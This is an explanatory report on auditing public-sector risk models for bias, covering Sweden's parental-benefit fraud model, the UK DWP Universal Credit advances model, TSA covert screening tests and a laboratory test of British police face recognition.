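The dataset covers 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017, 5,082 of them selected by the model and 1,047 at random. It records whether investigators found a mistake in each person's application, but not whether the mistake was deliberate. Lighthouse received it in five versions, each splitting the same people by one characteristic: sex, income, education, birth abroad or foreign background. A person has a foreign background if they, or both their parents, were born abroad. Nobody could link the versions, so the data cannot show, for example, how the model treated foreign-born women.

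The model's own cases cannot show how many people in each group had made a mistake, but the random cases can. Men made up 43.94% of the random cases, which implies that about 429,600 of the 977,730 applicants that year were men. Investigators' findings in the random cases then give the share of men who had made a mistake, and so:

false-flag rate = false flags in the group ÷ (applicants in the group × (1 − mistake rate))

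For example, if 20% of men had made a mistake, about 343,700 had not. If the model had flagged 1,000 of those men, the false-flag rate for men would be 0.29%. Both the 20% and the 1,000 are invented. The number of missed cases is the total number of mistakes men had made minus the number the model found.

This table shows what Lighthouse Reports found. Precision is the share of the model's flags that turned out to be right.

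| Groups compared | Chance of selection | Chance of a false flag for someone who made no mistake | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | More than 1.5 times | More than 1.7 times | 1.08 times higher for men |
| Foreign background, compared with Swedish | Almost 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times higher for foreign background |
| No university degree, compared with a degree | 3.3 times | More than 3 times | 1.19 times higher for people without a degree |
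| Income below the median, compared with above | 3.0 times | More than 3 times | 1.09 times higher for lower incomes |

The model was also more likely to miss mistakes by men, people with a Swedish background, graduates and higher earners.

The model selected 5,082 cases, about 0.5% of applicants, so the risk to any one applicant was small. Chance has some effect on the ratios because there are few random cases. The true selection ratio for women could plausibly be between about 1.3 and 1.7, but chance is very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

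The result for women is the most striking, because women in the random cases had not made more mistakes than men. The 2006 experiment estimated that excess use made up 19% of women's total use of the benefit and 28% of men's. These figures measure something slightly different and were 11 years old by 2017, but they were no reason to expect a good model to pick more women.

### When measures of fairness conflict

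In 2016 the US newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending, was more likely to wrongly label Black defendants as future criminals than white defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, objected to ProPublica's measure. Researchers have since listed dozens of definitions of fairness, some of which are incompatible with each other.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
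| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Made a mistake | 300 | 100 |
| Flagged by the model | 300 | 100 |
| Flagged correctly | 150 | 50 |
| False flags | 150 | 50 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Share of mistakes found | 50% | 50% |
| False-flag rate | 150 of 700 (21%) | 50 of 900 (6%) |

The model is equally precise for both groups and finds the same share of mistakes in each. Yet a person in Group A who has done nothing wrong is almost four times as likely to face an investigation as such a person in the other group. The agency could even out the false-flag rates by flagging fewer people in Group A, but it would then find a smaller share of that group's mistakes. When groups make mistakes at different rates, an imperfect model cannot be equal on all these measures, so someone who defends the model using a different measure than its critics use isn't necessarily being evasive.

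The agency's suspicions proved right more often for people with a foreign background than for others. This gives it a real defence against the charge that it investigated them on weaker grounds, since one would then expect its suspicions about them to prove right less often. The defence is not conclusive, because an average over all flags reveals little about the borderline cases. It also does little for the people with a foreign background who had made no mistake and were 2.4 times as likely to face an investigation.

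The agency cannot defend its treatment of women by pointing to a conflict between measures, because women come out worse on all of them. Women made no more mistakes than men, but the model selected them more often and was less often right when it flagged them.

Lighthouse also compared each group's share of the people flagged with its share of all mistakes in the random cases. The invented model above would pass this test, because Group A made 75% of the mistakes and received 75% of the flags. The Swedish model failed it for all four disadvantaged groups in the earlier table. So even where a group had a higher mistake rate, that did not fully explain how often the model flagged its members. The ISF had used a similar measure in 2018. The agency could still reply that a model which flags only the top half a percent of scores will flag more people from groups whose mistakes are easier to predict,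 even if other groups make as many. That may be true, but nobody outside the agency can check it without the model's inputs.

### Whether a human decision removes the harm

The agency did not dispute Lighthouse's figures or methods. It argued that being wrongly selected is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. It told Computer Weekly that people entitled to the benefit would receive it whether or not the system flagged them.

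A careful investigator will clear an innocent parent, but the parent may still have to wait for the money and answer intrusive questions. Investigators also make mistakes. In Michigan, the state later reversed 44% of the fraud findings that staff had handled after a computer flag. An investigator who looks at one file at a time also cannot see that too many of the people flagged are women.

The agency had a procedure to ensure that its models treated groups equally. When the reporters asked why it needed one if being investigated did not disadvantage people, it said only that this was "appropriate".

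It also argued that models find more mistakes than random selection, and that banks and insurers use them too. This is probably right, and a model that beats random selection puts fewer innocent people through an investigation for each mistake found. But such a model can still select women for investigation more often than their mistakes justify, so the argument does not answer the criticism.

### Why the model passes the agency's own test

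The reporters obtained a document describing the agency's equal-treatment procedure, which it designed after rejecting the ISF's findings.

1. The agency compares a group's share of the model's cases with its share of the random cases. The model fails if the share has doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points. If it passes, the agency does no further tests for that group.
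2. If it fails, the agency compares the group's share of all the model's flags with its share of the correct ones. A difference of more than 10 points is a failure.
3. If the model fails again, a unit in the legal department decides whether the agency can use it anyway.

Lighthouse ran the 2017 data through the first two steps. The only group to fail the first step was people with a university degree, whose share had halved. Every group passed the second, so the agency could have kept using the model unchanged.

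The figures for women show how lenient the first step is. Women made up about 56% of the random cases. If the model was 1.5 times as likely to select a woman as a man, women made up about 66% of its cases, a rise of only 10 points. The model would not have failed until men's share had halved, which would have put women's share at 78%. A woman would then have been about 2.8 times as likely as a man to face an investigation.

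The second step is more deeply flawed because both of its figures come from people the model selected. If a model selects too many women, its correct flags will also include too many women, and the two shares will still roughly match. With the 2017 ratios, women received about 66% of the flags and 64% of the correct ones. The model would have passed even if its flags on men had been correct about 1.5 times as often as its flags on women.

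The agency already had the data for a better test, because it had investigated over a thousand people at random and recorded who had made a mistake. But its procedure uses those cases only to count how many people belong to each group. Because it does not use the recorded mistakes, it cannot detect that, among people who did nothing wrong, women are more likely to be investigated. The agency confirmed that it uses the procedure but would not disclose any results or say how often a model had reached the third step.

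### Counting two wrong days as fraud

The agency defended its secrecy by pointing to the scale of the fraud. It estimates that it wrongly pays out 1.3 billion kronor (€113 million) a year in this benefit, including 800 million that parents obtain through intentional fraud. These figures have appeared in its annual reports and in the press, and helped the agency win new powers.

The estimate of mistakes comes from a random sample, which is the right method. Caseworkers found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of applications, but they did not assess whether the parent had meant to deceive. The agency then classified every application with two or more such days as fraud, even though it had acknowledged in a 2019 memo that mistakes in these claims can be unintentional.

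Out of 1,000 applications, about 202 would contain a mistake. Under the two-day rule, the agency would count almost 50 of those as fraud. Lighthouse Reports calculated that a four-day rule would cut that share from nearly a quarter to just over 6%, or about 12 applications. The estimated cost of fraud would fall less steeply, because applications with many wrong days cost the most.

A four-day threshold would be no better than a two-day one at identifying intent. A parent who enters the wrong week gets five days wrong with one mistake, while a parent who lies about one Friday counts as honest under either threshold. The agency refused to explain why it chose two days, saying that an explanation would help people commit fraud. It is hard to see how it would, since the agency uses the threshold to label applications in a statistical estimate, not to decide whom to investigate.

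Court records give a much lower figure. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 cases of suspected fraud in this benefit and referred 1,686 to the police. The next year prosecutors reported the outcomes of 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. Convictions understate fraud because intent is hard to prove. Having the fraud investigators examine intent in a random sample of the mistaken applications would give a better estimate.

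### How the model came to an end

Two days after the story appeared, the press reported that the Equality Ombudsman, which enforces Sweden's Discrimination Act, was urging people who felt the model had discriminated against them to complain. No one complained, according to an audit that the Swedish government reprinted with its reply in *Riksrevisionens rapport om statens arbete för att motverka risker för etnisk diskriminering* (Regeringen, 2026). Affected people had received no notice, so a mother whose payment was late could not know whether the model had caused the delay, let alone whether it would have flagged a man.

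The ombudsman could have opened an inspection without a complaint but chose not to. Its staff told the auditors that an inspection without an individual victim could not lead to compensation or a court precedent, and might take more work. They did alert other supervisory authorities to the risks.

The data protection authority, IMY, did not need a victim to come forward before it could investigate. In June 2025 it opened an inspection, citing the Lighthouse article as one reason. In its letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY asked whether the agency used AI to choose whom to check, what personal data it processed and whether it had assessed the risks. The agency answered on 5 September that it had used a machine-learning risk profile but had withdrawn it a little over a month earlier.

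IMY closed the case on 18 November without deciding whether the model had been legal, because the processing it had meant to examine had stopped (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). The US government had similarly tried to end Yonas Fikre's lawsuit by taking him off the No Fly List. IMY's decision did not require the agency to tell people that the model had flagged them, whereas the Dutch parliament had insisted on letters to everyone in the tax authority's register.

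The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped using the model in order to assess whether it complied with new EU rules on AI. It told the auditors that some of the model's indicators might be prohibited under those rules, but denied that the selection had been legally discriminatory. It has no current plans to bring the model back, partly because employers now send it data on staff absences. This data can reveal a parent who claimed the benefit while at work, but not one who stayed at home with a healthy child, which the agency's 2019 memo listed among the main risks.

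The inspection and the new EU rules may both have contributed to the withdrawal. The ISF's finding alone had not been enough in 2018, when the agency could reject it and keep using the model.

### The 2026 audit of seven agencies

The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (April 2026) examined how seven agencies, including the Social Insurance Agency, the police, the tax agency and customs, guard against ethnic discrimination in their decisions. It found that the agencies rarely looked for discrimination unless someone had reported a specific incident. The auditors did not look for discrimination themselves. In the office's *Neglected preventive work to counteract ethnic discrimination in decision-making*, the project leader said that agencies often acted only after a complaint or a court ruling, although victims can find discrimination hard to detect and prove.

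Some agencies told the auditors that they had seen no reason to look for risks because they received few complaints. The seven agencies could name only two cases from 2015 to 2025 in which someone had proved ethnic discrimination. The small numbers of complaints and proven cases are not good evidence that discrimination is rare.

The Equality Ombudsman had put little pressure on state authorities. Between 2022 and 2024 it received about 270 complaints of ethnic discrimination by 92 state authorities and opened inspections into 17. None of the inspections it had completed by June 2025 led to criticism.

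The law explains part of this. The ombudsman can examine how police and customs officers treat people, but not whom they choose to stop. One train passenger complained that customs officers had questioned nobody else in the carriage, and that everyone else there had blond hair and blue eyes. The ombudsman could judge only the officers' manner, and found nothing wrong with it. But it can examine the Social Insurance Agency's decisions. In those three years it received 41 complaints of ethnic discrimination about social insurance, unemployment insurance and student aid, and did not open an inspection into any of them.

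The auditors found a few agencies that had looked for problems without waiting for a complaint. The police, for example, had helped pay for a study of drug investigations. About 30% of cases against people whose mothers were born in Africa or south-west Asia ended with a finding of no crime, compared with about 15% for people whose mothers were born in the Nordic countries. An agency can make this comparison of precision from its own records, without a random sample of cases, but it leaves out offenders whom the police never stopped.

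The Social Insurance Agency had caseworkers listen to one another's phone calls. It found that they tended to assume that people with foreign-sounding names spoke no Swedish, and wrote to them instead of phoning, which could delay their cases. Someone who received a letter would not have known that other people got a call.

Many agencies said they were unsure whether data protection law allowed them to study ethnic origin. The auditors replied that most of the agencies had never investigated what was possible. Country of birth does not always count as sensitive data, and interviews or observation may not require personal records.

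The Social Insurance Agency now reviews its selection profiles for discriminatory indicators before using them and is developing a way to check which people the profiles select in practice. Whether this works better than its earlier procedure will depend largely on whether the agency uses error rates from randomly selected cases.

The auditors recommended that the ombudsman consider opening inspections even where there is no individual victim. In August 2026 the Swedish government agreed that discrimination is at clear risk of going undetected because agencies do not look for it. It has instructed the ombudsman to help agencies examine the risks in their own work, including those from AI, and to report back by March 2028.

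## The UK's fraud model for benefit advances

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the welfare system, also uses machine learning to look for benefit fraud. Unlike Sweden's agency, it has published a test of whether its model treats different groups equally, after campaigners, auditors and a parliamentary committee pressed it for years. The figures are detailed enough for outsiders to find a fault in the department's reasoning, but they don't include how many people the model wrongly flags.

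### What happens to a flagged claimant

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants usually wait about five weeks for their first payment. Until then they can ask for an advance, a loan of up to the amount they expect to receive. The Department for Work and Pensions paid 1.4 million advances, worth about £0.8 billion, in the year to March 2025.

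Fraudsters exploited the online application system. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, recounts that in 2020 auditors reported about 100,000 suspicious requests over 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used the model since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

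The model learned from older claims that fraud investigators had already judged fraudulent or genuine, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *DWP Data Protection Impact Assessment*. It therefore had the selective-labels problem from the start. It gives each new request a risk score, and a member of staff reviews any request that scores above a threshold, as Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* explains. The review happens before the department pays.

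According to the Department for Work and Pensions' transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, reviewers do not know a request's score or that the model picked it. They also receive randomly chosen requests that the model rated low risk. These are good precautions. Michigan's fraud investigators, by contrast, knew when the computer had flagged someone.

Claimants flagged by the model wait for a reviewer to check their request. If the reviewer approves it, the median delay is one day, while people not flagged by any fraud control typically get their money the same day. The department has not published how long the slowest cases took, which matters to someone who asked for an advance because they had no money for food. If the reviewer refuses the request, the claimant can appeal in the ordinary way or ask again, and their Universal Credit claim does not automatically end.

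The department does not tell claimants that the model flagged them. Its general privacy policy, which is the same for everyone, says only that it may use artificial intelligence to detect fraud. The data protection assessment listed the risk that people would not know the department had profiled them, and the department responded by adding AI to the policy. Its data protection advisers noted that it was not considering more detailed notices because it wanted to protect its work against fraud. Reviewers cannot tell a claimant why the money is late, because they do not know. Withholding this information from reviewers is worthwhile, but the department could still tell claimants after it has made its decision.

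### How the department tested the model

The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment published that July, covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. If someone made several requests, analysts picked one at random. They then compared groups on two measures:

- the referral rate, meaning the share of a group's requests that the model flagged
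- the correct-referral rate, meaning the share of those flagged requests that a reviewer refused

For each measure, the department divided the group's rate by the rate for the largest group. A result of 2 means the group's rate was twice as high. The department calls a difference "notable" if the result is below 0.80 or above 1.25, and it also checked whether chance could explain the difference.

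A separate check compared the model with random selection. Analysts combined random samples of low-risk and high-risk requests, and found that fraud was 2.9 times as common among the requests the model flagged as in the combined sample. The department says the two samples were combined "in equal proportions", which probably means that analysts took the same fraction of each group, so that the result resembled all requests. An unweighted half-and-half mix could not have produced a figure of 2.9, because half of it would have had the same fraud rate as the flagged requests, whose rate could then be at most twice that of the whole sample.

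The random sample could also show how often the model wrongly flags or misses people in each group. The department published no such breakdown, and the sample may be too small for one. As in Sweden, the published fairness measures show only how many people the model flagged and what happened to them afterwards.

### The results, and one comparison worked through

The department published ratios without the rates behind them, so some assumptions are necessary to see what they mean for claimants. Suppose the model flags 100 of every 10,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44, and reviewers refuse 20 of those and approve 80. The 80 are false flags. People aged 55 to 65 were 2.80 times as likely to be flagged, and a flag on them was 0.58 times as likely to be correct:

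flagged = 100 × 2.80 = 280

share correct = 20% × 0.58 = 11.6%

false flags = 280 × (1 − 0.116) ≈ 248

That is about three times as many false flags as in the younger group. If the 20% is wrong, the multiple changes but cannot fall below 2.8.

The assumed rates are rough but not arbitrary. Claimants aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44. Since the model cannot flag more than 100% of any group, it flagged at most about 2% of the 35 to 44 group. The 20% is based on the department's estimate that fraud and error made up no more than £60 million of the £0.8 billion in advances, or 7.5%. If 7.5% of requests were fraudulent and the model was 2.9 times better than random selection, about 22% of the requests it flagged would be fraudulent. The true share could be higher or lower, partly because the £60 million excludes fraud that the department stopped before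 paying.

This table applies the same assumptions to every comparison group, each of which would have 80 false flags.

| Group | Compared with | Chance of a flag | Chance that a flag is correct | False flags per 10,000 requests, if the comparison group has 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 127 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 85 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 112 |
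| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 248 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 183 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 79 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 33 |

The model does worst with older claimants. It flags people aged 45 to 65 more often than those aged 35 to 44, and is less often correct when it does. The department conceded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for these ages, and promised to retrain it. The result of 49 for people over 65 is less certain because they made up only 0.1% of the cases, as most people that age receive a pension instead of Universal Credit.

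For non-UK nationals the two measures conflict, as they did for people with a foreign background in Sweden. The model's flags were correct about as often for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals (the 0.97 could be due to chance), but non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as UK nationals to face an unwarranted check. The department points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so some of the fraud recorded for a group may have been committed by people who do not belong to it.

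The department counted the results for couples and for people who reported an illness as good, because both ratios were below 1. It reasons that if the model flags a group less often, and its flags on that group are less often correct, then the flags match the amount of fraud in the group. This is a mistake. For any group:

share of flags that are correct = (fraudulent requests × share of them the model finds) ÷ requests flagged

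If one group has half as much fraud as another, and the model flags that group half as often and finds the same share of the fraud in both, then the group gets half as many correct flags and half as many flags overall. The share of flags that are correct is therefore the same in both groups, so the second ratio should be close to 1, whatever the first one is. For couples it was 0.24, so a flag on a couple was about a quarter as likely to be correct as a flag on a single claimant. In the worked example, the model flags couples less often than single claimants, but couples get almost as many false flags. They would get more false flags than single claimants if more than about 21% of the flags on single claimants were correct.

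All of these figures also count a flag as correct whenever a reviewer refused the request, so the model's score improves when a reviewer wrongly refuses a genuine claimant it flagged. The assessment gives no figures for successful appeals, which would reveal some of these errors.

### The characteristics nobody tested

The Equality Act 2010 protects people from discrimination on nine grounds, called protected characteristics. The department tested only age, which it can calculate from a date of birth. It did not test the other eight: sex, race, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership.

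The department's reason was missing data. Universal Credit claimants can choose whether to answer questions about these characteristics, and the department analyses the answers only if at least 70% of the relevant people give an answer other than "prefer not to say". Fewer than 70% of the people the model flagged did so. Some threshold makes sense, because people who skip the questions may differ from those who answer. But if flagged claimants keep skipping them, the department will never test the model for sex or race discrimination. Trendall reports that the human rights group Amnesty International told parliament the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

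The problem may be easier to solve than the department suggests. Researchers studying US tax audits estimated race from names and neighbourhoods, and the department could do the same. Stolen or invented identities would make the estimates unreliable for fraudulent requests, but most people wrongly flagged presumably used their own names. The department could also survey a sample of people it paid after a review and a sample it paid without one.

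The assessment describes nationality as mentioned but not protected by the Equality Act. This seems to conflict with section 9 of the Act, which defines race as including nationality. The 2.27 figure for non-UK nationals is therefore probably evidence about a protected characteristic, although comparing UK with non-UK nationals provides no evidence about any particular nationality or ethnic group.

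### Is it reasonable and proportionate to keep using the model?

The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination or harm to genuine claimants, and that continuing to use the model was "reasonable and proportionate". It gave four main reasons: a person always makes the decision, the delays are short, the model performs better than random selection, and the department would retrain the model where the results were poor.

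Caroline Selman, a researcher at the legal charity Public Law Project, told Trendall that the model's small savings raised questions about whether its use was proportionate. In a letter to parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, the department's top civil servant said the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, and that reviewers had refused about 7,000 of the requests it flagged (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). If one flag in five was correct, the model also delayed about 28,000 genuine requests. The department did not tell Trendall whether the model had saved more than it cost.

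The department had defended the model by writing that it helped to more than halve fraud on advances, but Schofield attributed most of the improvement to other controls. He also wrote that the department had no formal programme of random checks to measure this fraud and instead inferred the amount from wider statistics. The department does sample Universal Credit payments as a whole, and found that overpayments made up 8.5% of the money it paid out in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026).

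Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, wants the department to pause any model with unexplained disparities. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the group describes the advances model as "riddled with algorithmic bias" and objects that the department will not explain how the model picks people. The department could pause the model without leaving the money unprotected, because it runs several other fraud controls on advances. The assessment, however, presents the alternatives to the model as doing nothing or demanding evidence from every applicant.

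The figures on age support the critics. The model flagged people in their late fifties far more often and was much less often right about them, which is more than minimal cause for concern. Big Brother Watch's description fits less well for illness, because people who reported one were flagged about a third as often as others. The figures show an unequal burden on non-UK nationals but do not establish that the suspicions about them were weaker.

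It is harder to say whether the department should keep using the model. If nearly everyone wrongly flagged waits one extra day, even modest savings might justify the delay. But the department has not published the number of false flags, the longest delays or the number of wrong refusals, so nobody outside it can check its conclusion. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports four more machine-learning models in development and testing, so the department will have to make this judgement again.

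### How the results became public

The department at first refused to publish how the algorithms on trial worked or the results of the trials. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, a minister said there were no plans to release this information because fraudsters could use it.

The auditors then noted in a report on the department's accounts that the model had learned from historical claims and fraud referrals, and that the department was running a fairness analysis every week, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. The Public Accounts Committee, drawing on evidence from the Public Law Project, concluded that the department had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". Officials admitted to the committee that the pilot "did not work very well at first". Public Law Project's *DWP needs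 to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that the department promised to publish its fairness analyses with its 2023–24 accounts. The department still refused to explain how it would decide that a system was fair.

The Public Law Project used a freedom-of-information request to obtain an internal Department for Work and Pensions analysis from February 2024. *Revealed* (Booth, 2024) reported in December 2024 that the analysis had found a "statistically significant outcome disparity". According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the 11-page document covered age, disability, marital status and nationality, but the department saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". The department first published detailed results in July 2025 and wrote to the committee about them the next day (Department for Work and Pensions,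 2025).

Other documents took longer or came out with large gaps. Big Brother Watch reports that the department went to court to try to keep details of the model's data risks secret. The public version of the data protection assessment is still heavily redacted. The transparency record followed in December 2025, with 17 fields withheld on the grounds that they could help criminals. People can challenge redactions made under freedom-of-information law, but Selman told Trendall that there is no such route for transparency records.

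As with Sweden's model, the risk of helping fraudsters is a poor reason to withhold fairness results. The department has already published ratios that reveal more about whom the model tends to flag than the number of false flags by age group would.

Trendall reported in April 2026 that the Department for Work and Pensions would give details of the retraining in an "effectiveness assessment" later in the year. The department wrote to the committee about that assessment on 10 July, and the committee published the letter on 3 September (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026). If the retraining worked, the gap in false flags between older and younger claimants should have narrowed. A higher overall success rate would not show this, because the model could become more accurate for everyone except older people.

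### The review of nationality discrimination

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA) protects the rights that citizens of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway kept in Britain after Brexit. It reviewed the model after other organisations had raised concerns and it had done its own research, so it did not have to wait for a flagged claimant to complain. It closed the review on 6 August 2026 with no further action, according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

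The department's main assurance to the IMA was that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model. It gave this information in discussions and during a visit, but some of the material is classified, so outsiders cannot examine it. Leaving nationality out does not guarantee equal treatment, because other inputs may be related to it. The US tax authority's selection system did not use race but still produced a racial gap.

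The IMA concluded that the people it protects were not "at any increased risk of experiencing disadvantage" because of the model. Yet the fairness assessment, which the IMA had discussed with the department, shows that non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to be flagged. The IMA's conclusion could still hold if the model flags EU citizens less often than other non-UK nationals, or if the IMA does not regard being flagged as a disadvantage. But it published no figures on how often EU citizens are flagged, and it did not argue that being flagged is not a disadvantage.

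The IMA also relied on a report from the data protection regulator, a National Audit Office report on the department's accounts, and the transparency record, which the department wrote itself. The IMA gave no year for the accounts report. The latest one, from four weeks before the review closed, does not mention the model, so the IMA may have meant an earlier one. The auditors' earlier description of weekly fairness checks is evidence that the department was testing the model, but it does not show that the model passed those checks.

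The IMA invites people to report problems so that it can spot wider patterns, but EU citizens do not know when the model has flagged them.

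## Tests with planted cases: airport security and police face recognition

The body that reviewed Britain's benefit fraud model for nationality discrimination relied largely on documents and on what the department told it. A planted test is more direct because testers put made-up or known cases through a working system, compare the results with the right answers and count the failures. They do not need to find anyone the system has harmed.

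Sometimes the testers are a red team, people assigned to make a system fail so that its faults are found before they do harm. US officials test airport screening this way. Screening depends mainly on staff and scanning machines, so the results don't show how accurate AI is. An outside laboratory can do similar testing, as one did for the machine-learning software that British police use to search for faces.

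### Covert tests at US airports

In a covert test, an undercover tester tries to get a gun or a simulated bomb past airport screeners. Both TSA and the homeland security department's inspector general run these tests. A random sample of real passengers could not replace them, because bombs are so rare that a search of a million bags might find none.

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) describes two TSA offices that ran such tests. Inspection looked for weaknesses anywhere in the system, including in the screening procedures. Security Operations tested only whether screeners followed the procedures. GAO staff watched 26 tests at five airports and analysed the results of about 15,600 more, comparing tests run by airport staff with the same tests run by headquarters staff. GAO concluded that Security Operations had been unable to ensure the quality of its results. Three years earlier, GAO had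 called the detection rates from a previous TSA testing programme unreliable. In July 2018 TSA began moving all the tests to Inspection.

The detection rates are classified, and the best-known figure was leaked. ABC News' *Undercover DHS tests find widespread security failures* reported in 2015 that the inspector general's testers had got past the screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reported that the inspector general, John Roth, told Congress the results had not surprised TSA, because its own tests had shown similar failures.

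That 96% is not an estimate of how many real weapons get through. John Pistole, a former head of TSA, had argued that testers know the screening rules and can do things that "not even the best terrorists would be able to do". But an attacker could learn the rules from an insider, so the weaknesses that the testers found still needed fixing.

DHS OIG (2019), the inspector general's office, told Congress that its four covert tests since 2014 had continued to reveal "persistent and troubling problems". Its *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) reported weaknesses in the screeners' performance and the equipment. *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) reported the same weaknesses in checked baggage screening, and weak procedures as well. The public versions leave out the numbers, so outsiders cannot tell whether screening improved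 from one test to the next. ABC News described one exception, a review of checked baggage screening that found no noticeable improvement since 2009, although TSA had spent $540 million on equipment and $11 million on training.

TSA has been slow to fix what the testers find. In 2008 GAO recommended that TSA record the causes of failed tests. In 2015 TSA set up a process to address weaknesses that affected the whole system, and Inspection submitted nine of them. By September 2018 TSA had formally resolved none of the nine, and in some cases officials had taken up to seven months to decide which office was responsible. GAO reported that the department later added deadlines for the main steps.

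### Threat images on X-ray screens

TSA also tests the staff who read X-ray images. According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, software projects a fictional gun or explosive onto the image of a real passenger's bag, and TSA measures whether the operator spots it. This is much cheaper than sending in an undercover tester, whom the operator might recognise. TSA can also show the same image to many operators and compare their results. The tests also give operators practice at finding things they would otherwise almost never see.

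However, a projected image tests only whether a screener spots a suspicious shape. It cannot test whether the screener then searches the right bag and finds the object, because there is no real object. A covert test covers the whole sequence, but TSA can run far fewer of them.

### The tests count missed threats only

Covert testers always carry something forbidden, so a screener who stops one is always right. The test can reveal a missed case but never a false flag. Suppose two checkpoints each face 100 testers and 10,000 harmless passengers. (The numbers are invented.)

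| | Testers missed | Harmless passengers searched |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 10 of 100 | 500 of 10,000 |
| Checkpoint B | 5 of 100 | 3,000 of 10,000 |

A covert test ranks B first, even though B searches six times as many innocent people. An agency that judges itself by covert tests can therefore improve its record by searching more innocent people, while one that relies on complaints can improve its record by searching fewer.

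TSA could measure both kinds of error by sending in testers with unusual but permitted items, or by counting the ordinary searches that find nothing. Counting is easy at an airport because a search shows within minutes whether an alarm was false. A fraud suspicion or a watchlist entry can stay unresolved for years, so false alarms in those systems are harder to count and a planted test would be more useful.

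### How the laboratory tested the police face search

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photos that British police took of people in custody. Officers upload an image of an unknown person, for example from CCTV, and face recognition software returns the photos that look most similar. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

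The Home Office, the interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the software. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the design:

1. The testers used photos of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. Each had posed for several, including a custody-style portrait, phone pictures and selfies.
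2. They built a database of about 180,000 real custody photos, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and White women and men.
3. They ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose portrait was in the database. The right answer was that portrait.
4. They ran 3,914 searches for volunteers whose portrait was not in the database. The right answer was an empty list.

The fourth step is missing from the airport tests because it can produce false flags. The result depends on the threshold, the similarity score a photo must exceed to get onto the list. Without a threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but it also returned somebody when the right person was not there.

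The false-match rate is the share of searches in the fourth step that returned anyone. The last row shows how often the software found the right person in the third step.

| Person searched for | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
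| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| All volunteers, false matches | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| All volunteers, right person found | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

At 0.80, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database was about 100 times as likely to return a false match as one for a White woman. That multiple is unreliable because the rate for White women is close to zero and only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. The true rate for Black women could plausibly be from 5% to 15%, but even 5% is far above the rate for White women. The false match rate was also higher for younger volunteers, at 5.2% for people in their twenties compared with 0.1% for those over 41.

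A high threshold removes the false matches but creates a different inequality. At 0.90, the software found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the White volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers.

The Home Office has refused to disclose which threshold police use, but it says the software finds a true match in over 99% of searches at that setting. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the differences in false matches are large.

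None of these percentages apply directly to real searches. The real database is about 100 times larger, so it has far more people who might resemble a suspect. It probably also contains many more photos of White men than of anyone else, whereas the test database had equal numbers, so the gap between groups could be wider or narrower in practice. CCTV stills are also often much worse than the volunteers' photos.

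### Why someone in the results may never know

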